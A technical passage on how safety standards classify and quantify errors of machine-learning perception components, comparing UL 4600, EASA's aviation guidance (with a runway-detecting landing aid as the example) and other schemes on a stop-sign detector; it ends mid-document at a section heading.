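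The false negative rate depends on which objects the testers count. Suppose a test drive passes 200 stop signs. The detector misses 3 of the 120 that are within 60 metres when the testers check, and 29 of the 80 that are between 60 and 100 metres away. The rate is 2.5% if the testers count only the nearer signs and 16% if they count all of them. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) is meant to make such differences visible by having testers write down their test oracle, the rule they use to decide whether an output is right. Without that rule, the error rates in a safety case are hard to interpret.

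Even a carefully defined rate combines dangerous misses with harmless ones. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, uses the example of a vehicle detector. A missed vehicle or a false alarm may be hazardous close to the car but benign far away. Too many benign mistakes can still make the car drive badly, but the paper's safety argument covers only the hazardous ones.

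To find dangerous perception errors, the paper describes errors as patterns. A frame misperception pattern is a function that takes the correct description of a scene and returns a set of wrong ones. If the correct description is "one stop sign, 40 metres ahead", the pattern might return every description that omits the sign. A broader pattern covers drives that contain such frames. A safety case can then claim that a particular dangerous pattern is sufficiently rare, which is more informative than a claim about all misses.

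For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels about 7 metres before braking and another 24 metres before it stops. If the detector first detects a stop sign when the car is 40 metres away, it has already made many errors, but the car can still stop in time. If it first detects the sign at 25 metres, the car will enter the junction. The team could therefore define the dangerous pattern as "no stop sign detected in any frame until the car is less than 31 metres away" and measure how often it occurs.

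Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025), in the journal version of *STEAM & MoSAFE*, work in the other direction, from the car's behaviour to the errors. They adapt the fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes, so that some causes are sequences of errors. An engineer would start with "car enters junction without stopping" and work down to the sequence of missed detections that could cause it. This suits perception because errors in successive frames often have the same cause. A sign half covered in snow in one frame will still be half covered in the next, so the detector will probably miss it again.

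### Objects and behaviour outside the detector's categories

Neither rate is very informative about objects that the developers left off the detector's list. The scope of the third edition, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), gives the example of a car that has to park during an event in a farm field with cows and randomly placed hay bales. If the detector's labels are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", it may miss a bale. Annotators using the same list would not have drawn a box around the bale either, so the test would not count a false negative. The detector could therefore get a perfect score even if the car would drive into the bale.

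A perception system might label a cow as a car. This would matter little if the planner only needed to avoid the space the cow takes up. But if the planner also used the label to anticipate movement, it might predict that the cow will stay still, like a parked car, and pass too close.

In another example from the scope, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire. People are ignoring the usual patterns of road use, and injured people at the exits are calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. A detector could find and correctly label every person while the prediction software wrongly forecasts that they will stay on the pavement. The car could also confuse a person waving for a taxi with one waving it away. These are errors about motion and intent, and the detector's false negative rate could be zero in both cases.

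The standard does not require a car to provide full service in such places. A company can exclude them from the operational design domain, but it then has to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. For instance, a company might exclude snow to avoid snow-covered stop signs. In the scope section's version of this example, the safety case still has to cover unforecast snow. The company argues that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough in the area for the added risk from these stops to be acceptable.

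Another example resembles the road with the removed lane markings. The company has excluded unpaved roads without markings and uses digital maps to keep the car off them. According to the scope, the argument must also cover roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving but still open to traffic. A team that worked through this example would at least have to consider roadworks, which the developers of the lane-keeping function in Smith and colleagues' example did not. The team might still miss the danger of traces of old markings, because the example is about a road with no lines at all.

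In a safety case that relies on UL 4600 alone, a team cannot use a watchful driver to make up for a weak detector. In AMLAS, one suggested response to poor light is to hand control back to the driver. UL 4600 covers whether the car carries out such a handover properly, for example by giving the full 10 seconds of warning it is supposed to give. It does not cover whether 10 seconds is enough or what the driver does afterwards.

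### How prompts differ from categories

UL 4600 does not require each error to belong in exactly one category, though a classification of errors works best that way. The topics in its scope mix wrong inputs with their causes, and one event can come under several of them. Smith and colleagues aim for one category per error with their four modes, and car engineers need something similar to choose between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The table applies five of UL 4600's topics to a car that misses a stop sign half covered in snow.

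| Topic in the scope | What a team could ask about the missed sign |
|---|---|
| Misleading or incomplete sensor data | Did the snow leave too little of the sign visible to the camera? |
| Incorrect or biased data, including training data | Did annotators skip signs under snow? |
| Inaccurate simulation models | Did the simulator show snow on roads but never on signs? |
| Defects in hardware, software and tools | Did a conversion program delete the labels of partly covered signs? |
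| Changes over the product's life | Has the road authority introduced a new sign since training? |

The answer to all five questions could be yes. For the mislabelled training set, ISO/PAS 8800 left room for dispute about whether labels deleted by a conversion program were a fault or an insufficiency. Under UL 4600, a team can record the problem as both a tool defect and incorrect training data, and start looking for evidence without settling that dispute. The team can look for the defect in the program and measure how the detector performs on snow-covered signs.

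The list format also lets the committee add a topic without redesigning anything. Late and missing outputs, which fit poorly into the hazard contribution modes, can have their own entry. The list is mainly useful for reminding people of things they would otherwise forget, and an entry can still help if it overlaps with another.

The scope of UL 4600 describes its lists of prompts as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Design teams are expected to add whatever is relevant to their own vehicle. A team that has dealt with every prompt has therefore shown that it considered the dangers the committee knew about, but the lists might omit others, such as a new kind of delivery robot on the pavement.

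The overlap between categories can lead to miscounting. Suppose missed signs in snow cause 2 serious crashes per billion kilometres and the car's other hazards cause 9. The true total is 11, above the company's limit of 10. If the sensor team and the data team both record the snow problem, the company will calculate 13 and may spend money on the wrong thing. If each team assumes the other has recorded it, the total will be 9 and the car will pass. Two assessors can also classify the same event differently, one as a sensor limitation and the other as a gap in the training data. A comparison of how common the two problems are in their records would then reflect the assessors' choices more than the car's performance.

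The hazard log could prevent much of this. If the company gives each hazard one entry, such as "car enters junction without stopping", and lists the relevant prompts beside it, it can add up the hazards without counting any twice. The prompts would then only be a check that nobody has forgotten a cause. But the standard leaves the method to the company, so an assessor should find out how the company calculated the total before relying on it.

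A company can also include work done under other standards in its safety case. UL 4600's scope names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such standards in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (last updated in September 2021). ISO/PAS 8800 appeared after UL 4600's third edition, but a list of known insufficiencies drawn up under it would be useful evidence for the perception clauses, as would an argument about a learned component built with AMLAS.

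### Assessment in practice

Koopman's answers describe two kinds of assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the technical substance. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The team's own experts are therefore the people most likely to notice a poor test oracle for the false negative rate, even though they may have chosen it themselves.

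The company does not have to publish the safety case. An assessment report shows how fully the company has met the standard's requirements but leaves out the contents of the case, so outsiders can learn that a car conforms to UL 4600 without learning how many pedestrians its detector misses.

The trucking company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Later that year, Edge Case, which helped start UL 4600 under its former name, Edge Case Research, spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the auditors reviewed the safety case's overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence, and compared it with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. They found it "well-structured" and in line with good practice. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's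 board, though the companies say he did not select the project or influence the findings.

This review is unusually broad, since earlier outside reviews in the industry had mostly looked at single technologies or test results. But the findings that Truck News reports are about the quality of the argument and include no error rates for the trucks' perception. They are some evidence that Aurora considered its hazards systematically, but much weaker evidence about how often its trucks fail to detect something.

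The committee is still working on the standard. In 2021, Koopman expected a new edition every year or two, but more than three years have passed since the third. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) take part in the committee's meetings, and the commission publishes the agendas. In April 2025, the committee discussed additional prompt elements, the scope of the safety case and difficulties with implementation, according to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Product Safety Letter lists a proposal dated 27 February 2026 on an "open autonomy safety case". According to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee was due to discuss proposals on 23 April, including an annex with an example safety case.

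Such an example could improve consistency more than further prompts would. If it traced one missed object from the test oracle through the hazard log to the total risk, two assessors would have a common model for classifying the next one. Teams might also copy it too closely, and a company whose trucks drive on motorways could end up with a careful argument about pedestrian risks that apply mainly to other companies' vehicles.

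## How EASA guidance links model errors to aircraft failure conditions

A company that follows UL 4600 decides for itself how many serious crashes are acceptable, whereas aviation regulators have already set limits for aircraft systems. To apply these limits, engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function went wrong. Those effects determine how often this may happen and how rigorously the engineers have to develop the equipment. They then work out what an ML component may contribute.

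EASA keeps this order in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work with a person as a team (Level 2). It is not binding, but companies can use it to see what EASA is likely to ask when they apply for approval.

### Severity, probability and assurance level

In aviation, a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, graded by severity. For example, a display showing wrong landing guidance without warning is the same failure condition whether the cause is a damaged cable, a software bug or a neural network. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, limits the average probability of each failure condition per flight hour. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level that normally goes with each severity class.

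| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

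An effect that does not matter for safety gets level E and no limit.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 3 million flight hours annually. At the limits, a particular hazardous condition would occur somewhere in this fleet about every three years, and a particular catastrophic one about every 330 years. Each limit applies to a single failure condition, so the total risk depends on how many conditions there are. To account for this when setting the catastrophic limit, regulators started from a target of one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic conditions per aircraft, and divided the target equally among them.

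### Why a trained model needs a failure rate

A development assurance level specifies the work engineers must do rather than a probability. If engineers follow recognised methods at the required level, regulators accept that the risk from remaining mistakes is low enough. EASA explains that the probability calculation then usually includes only hardware failures and unreliable input data.

Such a calculation would leave out a neural network's functional insufficiencies. When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA therefore wants applicants to estimate how often the model fails. It suggests nine steps:

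1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the model and of the ordinary software around it.
2. List the ways in which the component can fail.
3. Choose metrics for the model's performance and set provisional thresholds.
4. Translate the metrics into a probability for each failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model could do on new data, and add a margin.
6. Recalculate the probabilities with the margin.
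7. Work out how later processing changes them.
8. Look for conditions in which errors are unusually common, and restrict the system's use or change its design.
9. Write the safety requirements.

The fourth step is the hardest to justify. EASA acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

At first, EASA will accept only applications in which the ML component contains no hardware or software item at assurance level A or B. Applicants also may not reduce the assurance level of an item inside the component. EASA says it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

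### A neural network that looks for runways

The best-developed example in the concept paper is a landing aid built by Daedalean, a Zurich flight software company. EASA and Daedalean studied its design in a joint project that ended in March 2020, and EASA published the results as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues then spent a year studying the system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and described the flight tests in a 2022 report.

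The system is for light aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in images from a camera on the nose and marks its four corners. Ordinary software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and smooths the result over successive images. The display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the correct path.

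EASA puts this system at Level 1A, the lowest AI level, because it only gives the pilot information. The AI level describes how work is divided between person and machine, not how severe a failure could be. The system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, and to more severe ones if it is connected to an autopilot. A hazardous condition normally requires assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for an ML component, so an approved version would probably need another component, such as a conventional monitor, to meet that level.

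EASA's section on safety assessment contains no list of output error types. It tells the applicant to draw up a taxonomy of the component's failures and to work out how the system could detect each one. For the landing aid, preliminary hazard assessments are in the two project reports, while the concept paper describes functions and metrics. The main output failures follow from these:

| Function | Possible output failure | How to measure it |
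|---|---|---|
| Detect a runway | No runway reported although one is in view | Recall, the share of real runways found |
| Detect a runway | A road reported as a runway | Precision, the share of reported runways that are real |
| Locate the runway | A box in the wrong place | Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap measure used for stop signs |
| Calculate the aircraft's position | Guidance too high, too low or too far to one side | Size of the errors over a sequence of images |

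Another company might add "the display keeps showing an old value" or "the system finds the wrong runway at an airport with two". An applicant who leaves out a failure in effect gives it a probability of zero. The hazard contribution modes or the guidewords from software analysis could help applicants find missing failures. Aviation's order of work also gives some protection, because engineers first list "wrong guidance without warning" as an effect and then have to look for everything that could cause it.

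The metrics in the table do not show which failure condition an error contributes to. Suppose a pixel corresponds to 0.05 degrees and the network places the near end of the runway 4 pixels too low in the image. The system calculates that the aircraft is 0.2 degrees higher than it is, which is about 10 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres. A pilot who corrects for this will fly 10 metres below the proper path. If the network places the runway 4 pixels too high, the pilot will fly 10 metres above the path and may land too far along the runway. The two errors are the same size but contribute to different failure conditions. Cruceru and colleagues therefore analysed how errors in the network's output affect the calculated position.

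The FAA has since sponsored a similar study, in which Paul, Prince and colleagues use an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway to show how engineers can assess safety at several levels and find failure conditions specific to machine learning. Their use of "failure condition" seems closer to that in AMLAS, where it refers to what a component does wrong.

### Inputs outside the design domain

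A model's measured performance applies only to inputs within its operational design domain (ODD). Inputs can fall outside the ODD when a sensor fails or pilots fly the aircraft in new conditions. EASA expects applicants to detect such inputs and to plan for them separately at the level of the component and of the whole system.

The landing aid shows why the plans differ. Time of day and weather are part of the whole system's operational domain, while image brightness and contrast are part of the model's ODD. If the camera overexposes an image on a sunny afternoon, only the model is outside its domain, and the component could take a darker image and continue. After sunset, the whole system is outside its domain and cannot do its job, so it has to alert the pilot.

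A monitor can easily check whether an altitude is within a permitted range, but this check is not enough for images. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers, and each can be in range even when the image shows something absent from the model's training data. For such cases, EASA suggests a discriminator, a program that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Fenn and colleagues doubted that such monitors would catch unexpected inputs.

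EASA's definition of the ODD also includes how often its conditions occur. A monitor that checks one image at a time cannot detect a change in these frequencies, for instance when a flying school moves to an airfield where glare is common.

A monitor in the landing aid switches off guidance when an input looks unfamiliar or the aid's estimate of uncertainty is high. This replaces wrong guidance with no guidance, which is probably less severe because the pilot can see the runway. But the monitor can also switch off good guidance. Suppose the network gives wrong guidance on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor catches 99% of these but also interrupts 1% of good approaches. Wrong guidance then reaches the pilot once in a million approaches, but guidance disappears about once in 100. With one landing per flight hour, guidance would be lost at ten times the rate allowed for even a minor failure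 condition.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticises EASA for giving little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about the component. For example, a rule that pilots may use the system only in daylight does not specify how dark an image the network has to handle. A mistake in working out that limit could leave flights at dusk inside the system's domain but outside the data.

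### Two kinds of uncertainty

EASA requires applicants to list and classify the sources of uncertainty that affect the component. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the training data do not cover the whole ODD. Applicants can reduce it with suitable data, and EASA deals with it through learning assurance, a controlled process for collecting data and for training and testing the model. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as camera noise. Some of it always remains, so applicants have to minimise it and allow cautiously for its effect on the system.

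For the landing aid, a lack of images of runways with snow along their edges would cause epistemic uncertainty. When two careful annotators place the same corner of a hazy runway a pixel apart, the uncertainty is aleatory.

Some label errors do not fit either description well. Suppose the instructions told annotators to mark the edge of the paved shoulder instead of the edge of the runway. Every label would then be wrong in the same way, so the error would not be random, and adding more images labelled that way would not reduce it. Several independent people labelled and checked the images for the landing aid, but that would not have exposed a mistake in instructions they all followed. The project's comparison of labels with other data sources would have been more likely to expose it.

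EASA uses the term "inlier" for a related problem in the input data, a wrong value that looks valid. For example, a range check would accept a temperature of 30 degrees Fahrenheit recorded as 30 degrees Celsius.

### Allowing for new data

A model usually makes more errors on new data than on the data its developers used. EASA calls the error rate on new data the out-of-sample error and the rate on the developers' data the in-sample error. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. The applicant cannot measure the out-of-sample error before the system is in use, so they estimate an upper limit for the gap and add it to the in-sample error.

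Suppose the network places the runway wrongly in 0.2% of 100,000 test images that it did not train on. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result in statistics, gives an upper limit for the gap. For n independent images and a probability δ that the limit is wrong, it is

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With δ at 0.001, the gap is at most 0.59 percentage points, so the applicant would have to plan for an error rate of about 0.8%, four times the measured rate. More specialised formulas give a narrower margin. EASA expects that the first margin may be too large to meet the safety requirement. If so, the applicant can constrain the training to get a tighter limit or change the system around the model.

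This calculation assumes that the test images are independent and are like the images the system meets in use. However, hundreds of test images may come from one landing and look almost alike. The landing-aid project separated its data by runway and landing so that a model could not do well in the test just by recognising runways it had trained on. Cruceru and colleagues also compared performance on familiar and unfamiliar runways.

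EASA points out that the error rate is also an average, so it can hide conditions in which the network does much worse, such as low sun for the stop-sign detector. In the eighth suggested step, applicants therefore look for conditions with unusually many errors.

EASA hoped to refine this part of the guidance with results from MLEAP, a two-year research project run by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA has since published the project's final report.

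### From an error per image to a failure per flight hour

Testing the network gives an error rate per image, but the severity table sets limits per flight hour. The concept paper leaves the detailed measurements to the project reports, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the system processes 10 images a second during a two-minute approach, or 1,200 images, and gives a wrong position in 0.1% of them. The average flight lasts an hour and ends with one approach.

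If a single wrong image were enough to mislead the pilot, the probability of a failure on each approach would be

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Seven in ten approaches would have a failure, while the limit for a hazardous condition is one in 10 million. No realistic improvement to the network would reduce the failure rate to that limit.

If the smoothing software ignores isolated errors, guidance might go wrong only after four wrong images in a row. Assuming errors in successive images are independent, the probability that any four particular images are all wrong is 0.001⁴, or 10⁻¹². An approach contains 1,197 groups of four successive images, so the expected number of failures is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, and also per flight hour, which is far below the hazardous limit. If three wrong images in a row were enough, the result would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit.

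The calculation is valid only if errors in successive images are independent, which is almost certainly false because images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If the network is still wrong in 0.1% of all images, but is wrong 90% of the time after a wrong image, a new series of errors begins in one image in 10,000, and 73% of these series last for at least four images. The expected number of failures is then 1,200 × 0.0001 × 0.73, or about 0.09 per approach, which is more than 70 million times the earlier result.

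EASA's description of the landing aid says that combining the network with conventional filtering controls the dependence over time and stops error probabilities from building up. The filter can use information besides the images, such as how fast an aircraft can move, and may reject a series of errors that would pass a simple count. The applicant still has to test this on whole sequences. In the example verification for the landing aid, the requirements set conditions on how errors are distributed over sequences of images.

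A team could avoid the assumption about images by counting failed approaches directly. If it tests n independent approaches without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It would need 30,000 approaches without a failure to show a rate below one in 10,000, and 30 million to show one below the hazardous limit. Approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon are not independent either, so the team would need more than this in practice.

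The rest of the protection has to come from other parts of the system. Suppose the network gives misleading output on one approach in 10,000, a monitor that uses satellite positioning misses one in 100 of these errors, and the pilot overlooks one in 10 of those that remain. Multiplying the three gives 10⁻⁷, the hazardous limit. This again assumes independence, here between the errors of the network, the monitor and the pilot. Glare that disrupts the camera may also dazzle the pilot, which would make the true probability higher. EASA asks applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

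The failure rate per flight hour also depends on how people use the aircraft. A training aircraft that makes six approaches an hour has six times the failure rate of one that makes one. The limits can be less strict for light aircraft than for the large aeroplanes in the severity table, so a team has to know what kind of aircraft it is certifying before it can tell whether the network is good enough.

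*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from the second joint project, returns to several of these problems with a different example, a system that looks for other aircraft. The topics it identifies as needing more work include filtering over time, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and dividing assurance levels between the neural network and other components.

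### Checking the estimates in service

Some of the assumptions behind these figures can only be checked once aircraft are flying. EASA therefore requires applicants to decide in advance which data to record, and to set the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods they will use to check whether their assumptions still hold.

For the landing aid, the recorder could compare the network's output with satellite positioning and, where the airport has one, a radio landing system. Suppose the safety assessment allowed for a large disagreement on one approach in 1,000. After 20,000 approaches, the company would expect about 20. If it finds 45, the network is probably doing worse than the assessment assumed, even if there have been no accidents.

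When storage is limited, EASA allows the system to record only its outputs, or only the cases where sensors disagree or uncertainty is high. The company should then at least count all approaches, because 45 disagreements in 20,000 approaches is ten times the rate of 45 in 200,000. Comparing sensors also misses any error they share.

### The standard and the rules still in preparation

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee has already published a taxonomy, but according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. An applicant can use it for vocabulary but not to decide which outputs count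 as failures.

The standard itself, ED-324, should be more useful for that because it covers development and certification. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, while the working group's page at EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

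EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported in November that the agency had opened a three-month consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

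The Act brings a broader meaning of "performance" into aviation by defining it as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The metrics for the landing aid compare outputs with labels, so a network that marks the corners of a closed runway to the exact pixel does well on the metrics but fails in its purpose. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" but does not define any of these words. The closest term in EASA's 2024 glossary is "resilience", the ability to keep operating after an error or fault.

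The proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026. The proposal also covers Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. For a landing aid like the one in the example, Level 3 would remove the pilot who catches nine out of ten remaining errors. The network and the monitor would then together have to let through a tenth as many errors to stay within the same limit. The limit could also become stricter, because nobody would be there to land the aircraft by hand.

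## One stop-sign detector classified under all five schemes

Comparing the five schemes requires one component with stated requirements and a set of outputs to classify. Hawkins described a suitable component, a road-sign detector for a self-driving car, in a use case written for BSI in January 2025 to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. Paterson and colleagues, who include Hawkins, illustrate AMLAS with the same detector and nearly the same requirements. Some of the small differences in the wording of the requirements change the classification of an output.

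### The detector and its requirements

A camera sends video frames to ordinary software, which evens out the light, removes noise and resizes each frame. This software may also reject a frame that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera, and the car can then switch to a safe state. The neural network draws boxes around signs and labels them. The car stores the boxes and labels in a database with data from other sensors. The database has limited space, so it merges some objects and discards others, and the planning software uses what remains.

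Hawkins writes three safety requirements (SR) for the component and then two machine-learning requirements (MLR) for the model:

- SR1: The component detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The component rarely reports a stop sign where there is none on the planned path.
- SR3: The reported position of a stop sign is within 1.2 metres of the true one.
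- MLR1: The mean average precision for stop signs, a score that combines several kinds of error, is at least 0.90.
- MLR2: MLR1 holds across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The 80 metres in SR1 must give the car enough room to stop. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 84 km/h.

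The 95% is harder to interpret because Hawkins's wording allows a team to count the frames from all signs together. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car takes about 115 frames to cover the last 80 metres. A detector that misses each sign in five of these frames meets SR1, and the car will still stop. But if the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, a detector that misses 10 of them in every frame and finds the other 190 in every frame also reaches 95%. Hawkins derives SR1 from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which would presumably be much lower than 10. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, so a detector that misses one sign in every frame violates their version.

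SR2 is ambiguous in the BSI document. Where no stop sign exists on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. It could also mean that a false report breaks the rule only when the detector's own confidence exceeds 99%, so reporting a tree as a stop sign with 98% confidence would be acceptable. The most literal reading allows false reports in up to 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false report to be below 1% in each frame. Even this would allow one false report every five seconds at 20 frames a second, so the planner should brake only after the component reports a stop sign in several frames.

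### Different mistakes with the same score

SR1, SR2 and SR3 limit missed signs, false alarms and misplaced signs. MLR1 combines all of these in one number.

To calculate average precision, testers sort the detector's reports from most to least confident and work down the list, calculating recall (the share of signs found so far) and precision (the share of reports so far that are right) at each point. A report is right if its box overlaps the labelled box by enough, for example 0.5. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common version uses, at each level of recall, the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or above. Developers then take the mean over all classes of object, but MLR1 concerns only stop signs, so with a single overlap limit the mean is the average precision for that class.

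Suppose three invented detectors are tested on 100 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 frames with none.

| Detector | Found in the right place | Missed | Misplaced | False alarms | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.90 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Detector A has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where its curve ends. Detector B's 50 most confident reports are right, its next 25 are false alarms, and its last 50 are right. Its precision counts as 1 for the first half of the signs and as 100 out of 125, or 0.8, for the other half, so its average is 0.90. Detector C reports every sign, but its 10 least confident boxes are too far off to pass the overlap test, so it scores the same as A.

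All three detectors satisfy MLR1. But A and C locate only 90% of the signs correctly, which violates SR1. B raises a false alarm in 2.5% of the frames without a sign, which violates SR2 as Paterson and colleagues word it. Raising B's cut-off score would not fix this, because any cut-off that removes the false alarms also makes B miss half the signs.

Average precision cannot exceed the share of signs that the detector finds at its lowest cut-off. A minimum of 0.95 would therefore exclude A and C, but a minimum of 0.90 cannot guarantee the 95% in SR1 on the same frames. The score also depends on the mix of test frames. If the test had 10,000 frames without a sign and B raised false alarms in the same 2.5% of them, B would have 250 false alarms in the middle of its list instead of 25, and its average precision would fall to 0.64 although the detector had not changed. Paterson and colleagues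 expect verification data to contain an unusually large share of difficult cases, so the testers partly determine the score when they choose the frames.

Hawkins warns that a team must understand how the separate measures combine, and he requires it to justify the 0.90 limit against SR1, SR2 and SR3. For SR3, the team must show that a box whose overlap violates the mean average precision also violates the distance limit. A safety argument needs the metric to reject every box that violates the distance limit, but this would show only that it rejects no box within the limit.

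Suppose a sign 0.75 metres wide is 40 metres away and the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the sign is about 31 pixels wide. If the box is 1.5 pixels too small in each dimension, the overlap is still 0.91, but the car places the sign at 42 metres. The 2-metre error violates SR3, although the output counts as correct under the metric.

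The team also needs separate counts to choose between models. According to Hawkins, the team plots the models' mean average precision and selects the model with the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives. But a single score cannot show that trade-off. Paterson and colleagues instead plot each model against SR1 and SR2, which would separate A from B.

### Eight outputs in five schemes

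The next table is for a car that drives itself, acts on the detector's report, and has no other information to correct it. A missed sign is one that the detector doesn't report in any frame. The second column abbreviates the modes of Smith and colleagues, which combine expected or unexpected performance (E or U) with accurate output or an error (A or E). EASA's guidance is for aircraft, so the last column applies its method to the car and names the effect that engineers would have to grade. "Open" marks a classification that the document does not settle.

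| Output | Hazard contribution modes | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | EASA's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign is missed | EE | Counts against SR1 | AI error. Open: fault or insufficiency | False negative | Car enters junction without stopping |
| A tree is reported as a stop sign | EE | Counts against SR2 | AI error. Open: fault or insufficiency | False positive | Car stops suddenly |
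| A stop sign is placed 2 metres off | Open: EE or no mode | Violates SR3 | AI error. Open: fault or insufficiency | Open: correct, or both a false negative and a false positive | Open: effect depends on direction |
| A 30 sign is read as 60 | EE | Open: no requirement yet | AI error. Open: fault or insufficiency | False negative for "30", false positive for "60" | Car drives too fast |
| A 60 sign is read as 30 | Open: EE or no mode | Open: no requirement yet | AI error. Open: fault or insufficiency | False negative for "60", false positive for "30" | Car drives too slowly |
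| A stop sign for the exit lane is read correctly | Open: EA or UA | Open: no violation, or SR2 | Open: no AI error, or an insufficiency of specification | Neither, but the hazard counts | Car stops suddenly. Open: which component failed |
| A stop sign is missed in fog inside the ODD but rare in training | Open: EE or UE | Counts against SR1 and MLR2 | Performance insufficiency | False negative, and a gap in the training data | Car enters junction without stopping |
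| A stop sign is missed because of a memory fault | Open: UE or not covered | Counts against SR1. Open: place in the log | Random hardware fault | False negative, and a hardware defect | Car enters junction without stopping |

The ordinary missed sign belongs to the EE mode because SR1 permits some misses, so the team will have seen them in validation. The tree belongs there for the same reason.

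Under every scheme, the danger of an output depends on the car around the detector. Paterson and colleagues write that the likelihood and impact of each type of failure vary with the context and the vehicle. Suppose the car also has a reliable map of stop signs. The detector's output would still be wrong when it missed a sign, but the miss would lead to no hazard, so it would not belong to any of Smith and colleagues' modes. A team using AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 might receive a looser target from the vehicle engineers. A company following UL 4600 could enter a lower risk for the junction, and engineers using EASA's method could calculate a lower probability for the same effect.

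The object database can cause the opposite problem. If it discards a correctly detected stop sign to make room for other objects, the car will enter the junction even though the detector made no mistake. A list of detector errors would not include this event, but a company following UL 4600 or engineers using EASA's method would still have to address it because they examine the whole vehicle.

The documents also agree that good average performance would not excuse poor results in fog. AMLAS calls for a robustness requirement, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a report on the parts of the input space where the requirements are not met, and EASA calls for a search for conditions in which errors are unusually common.

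### What the output is compared with

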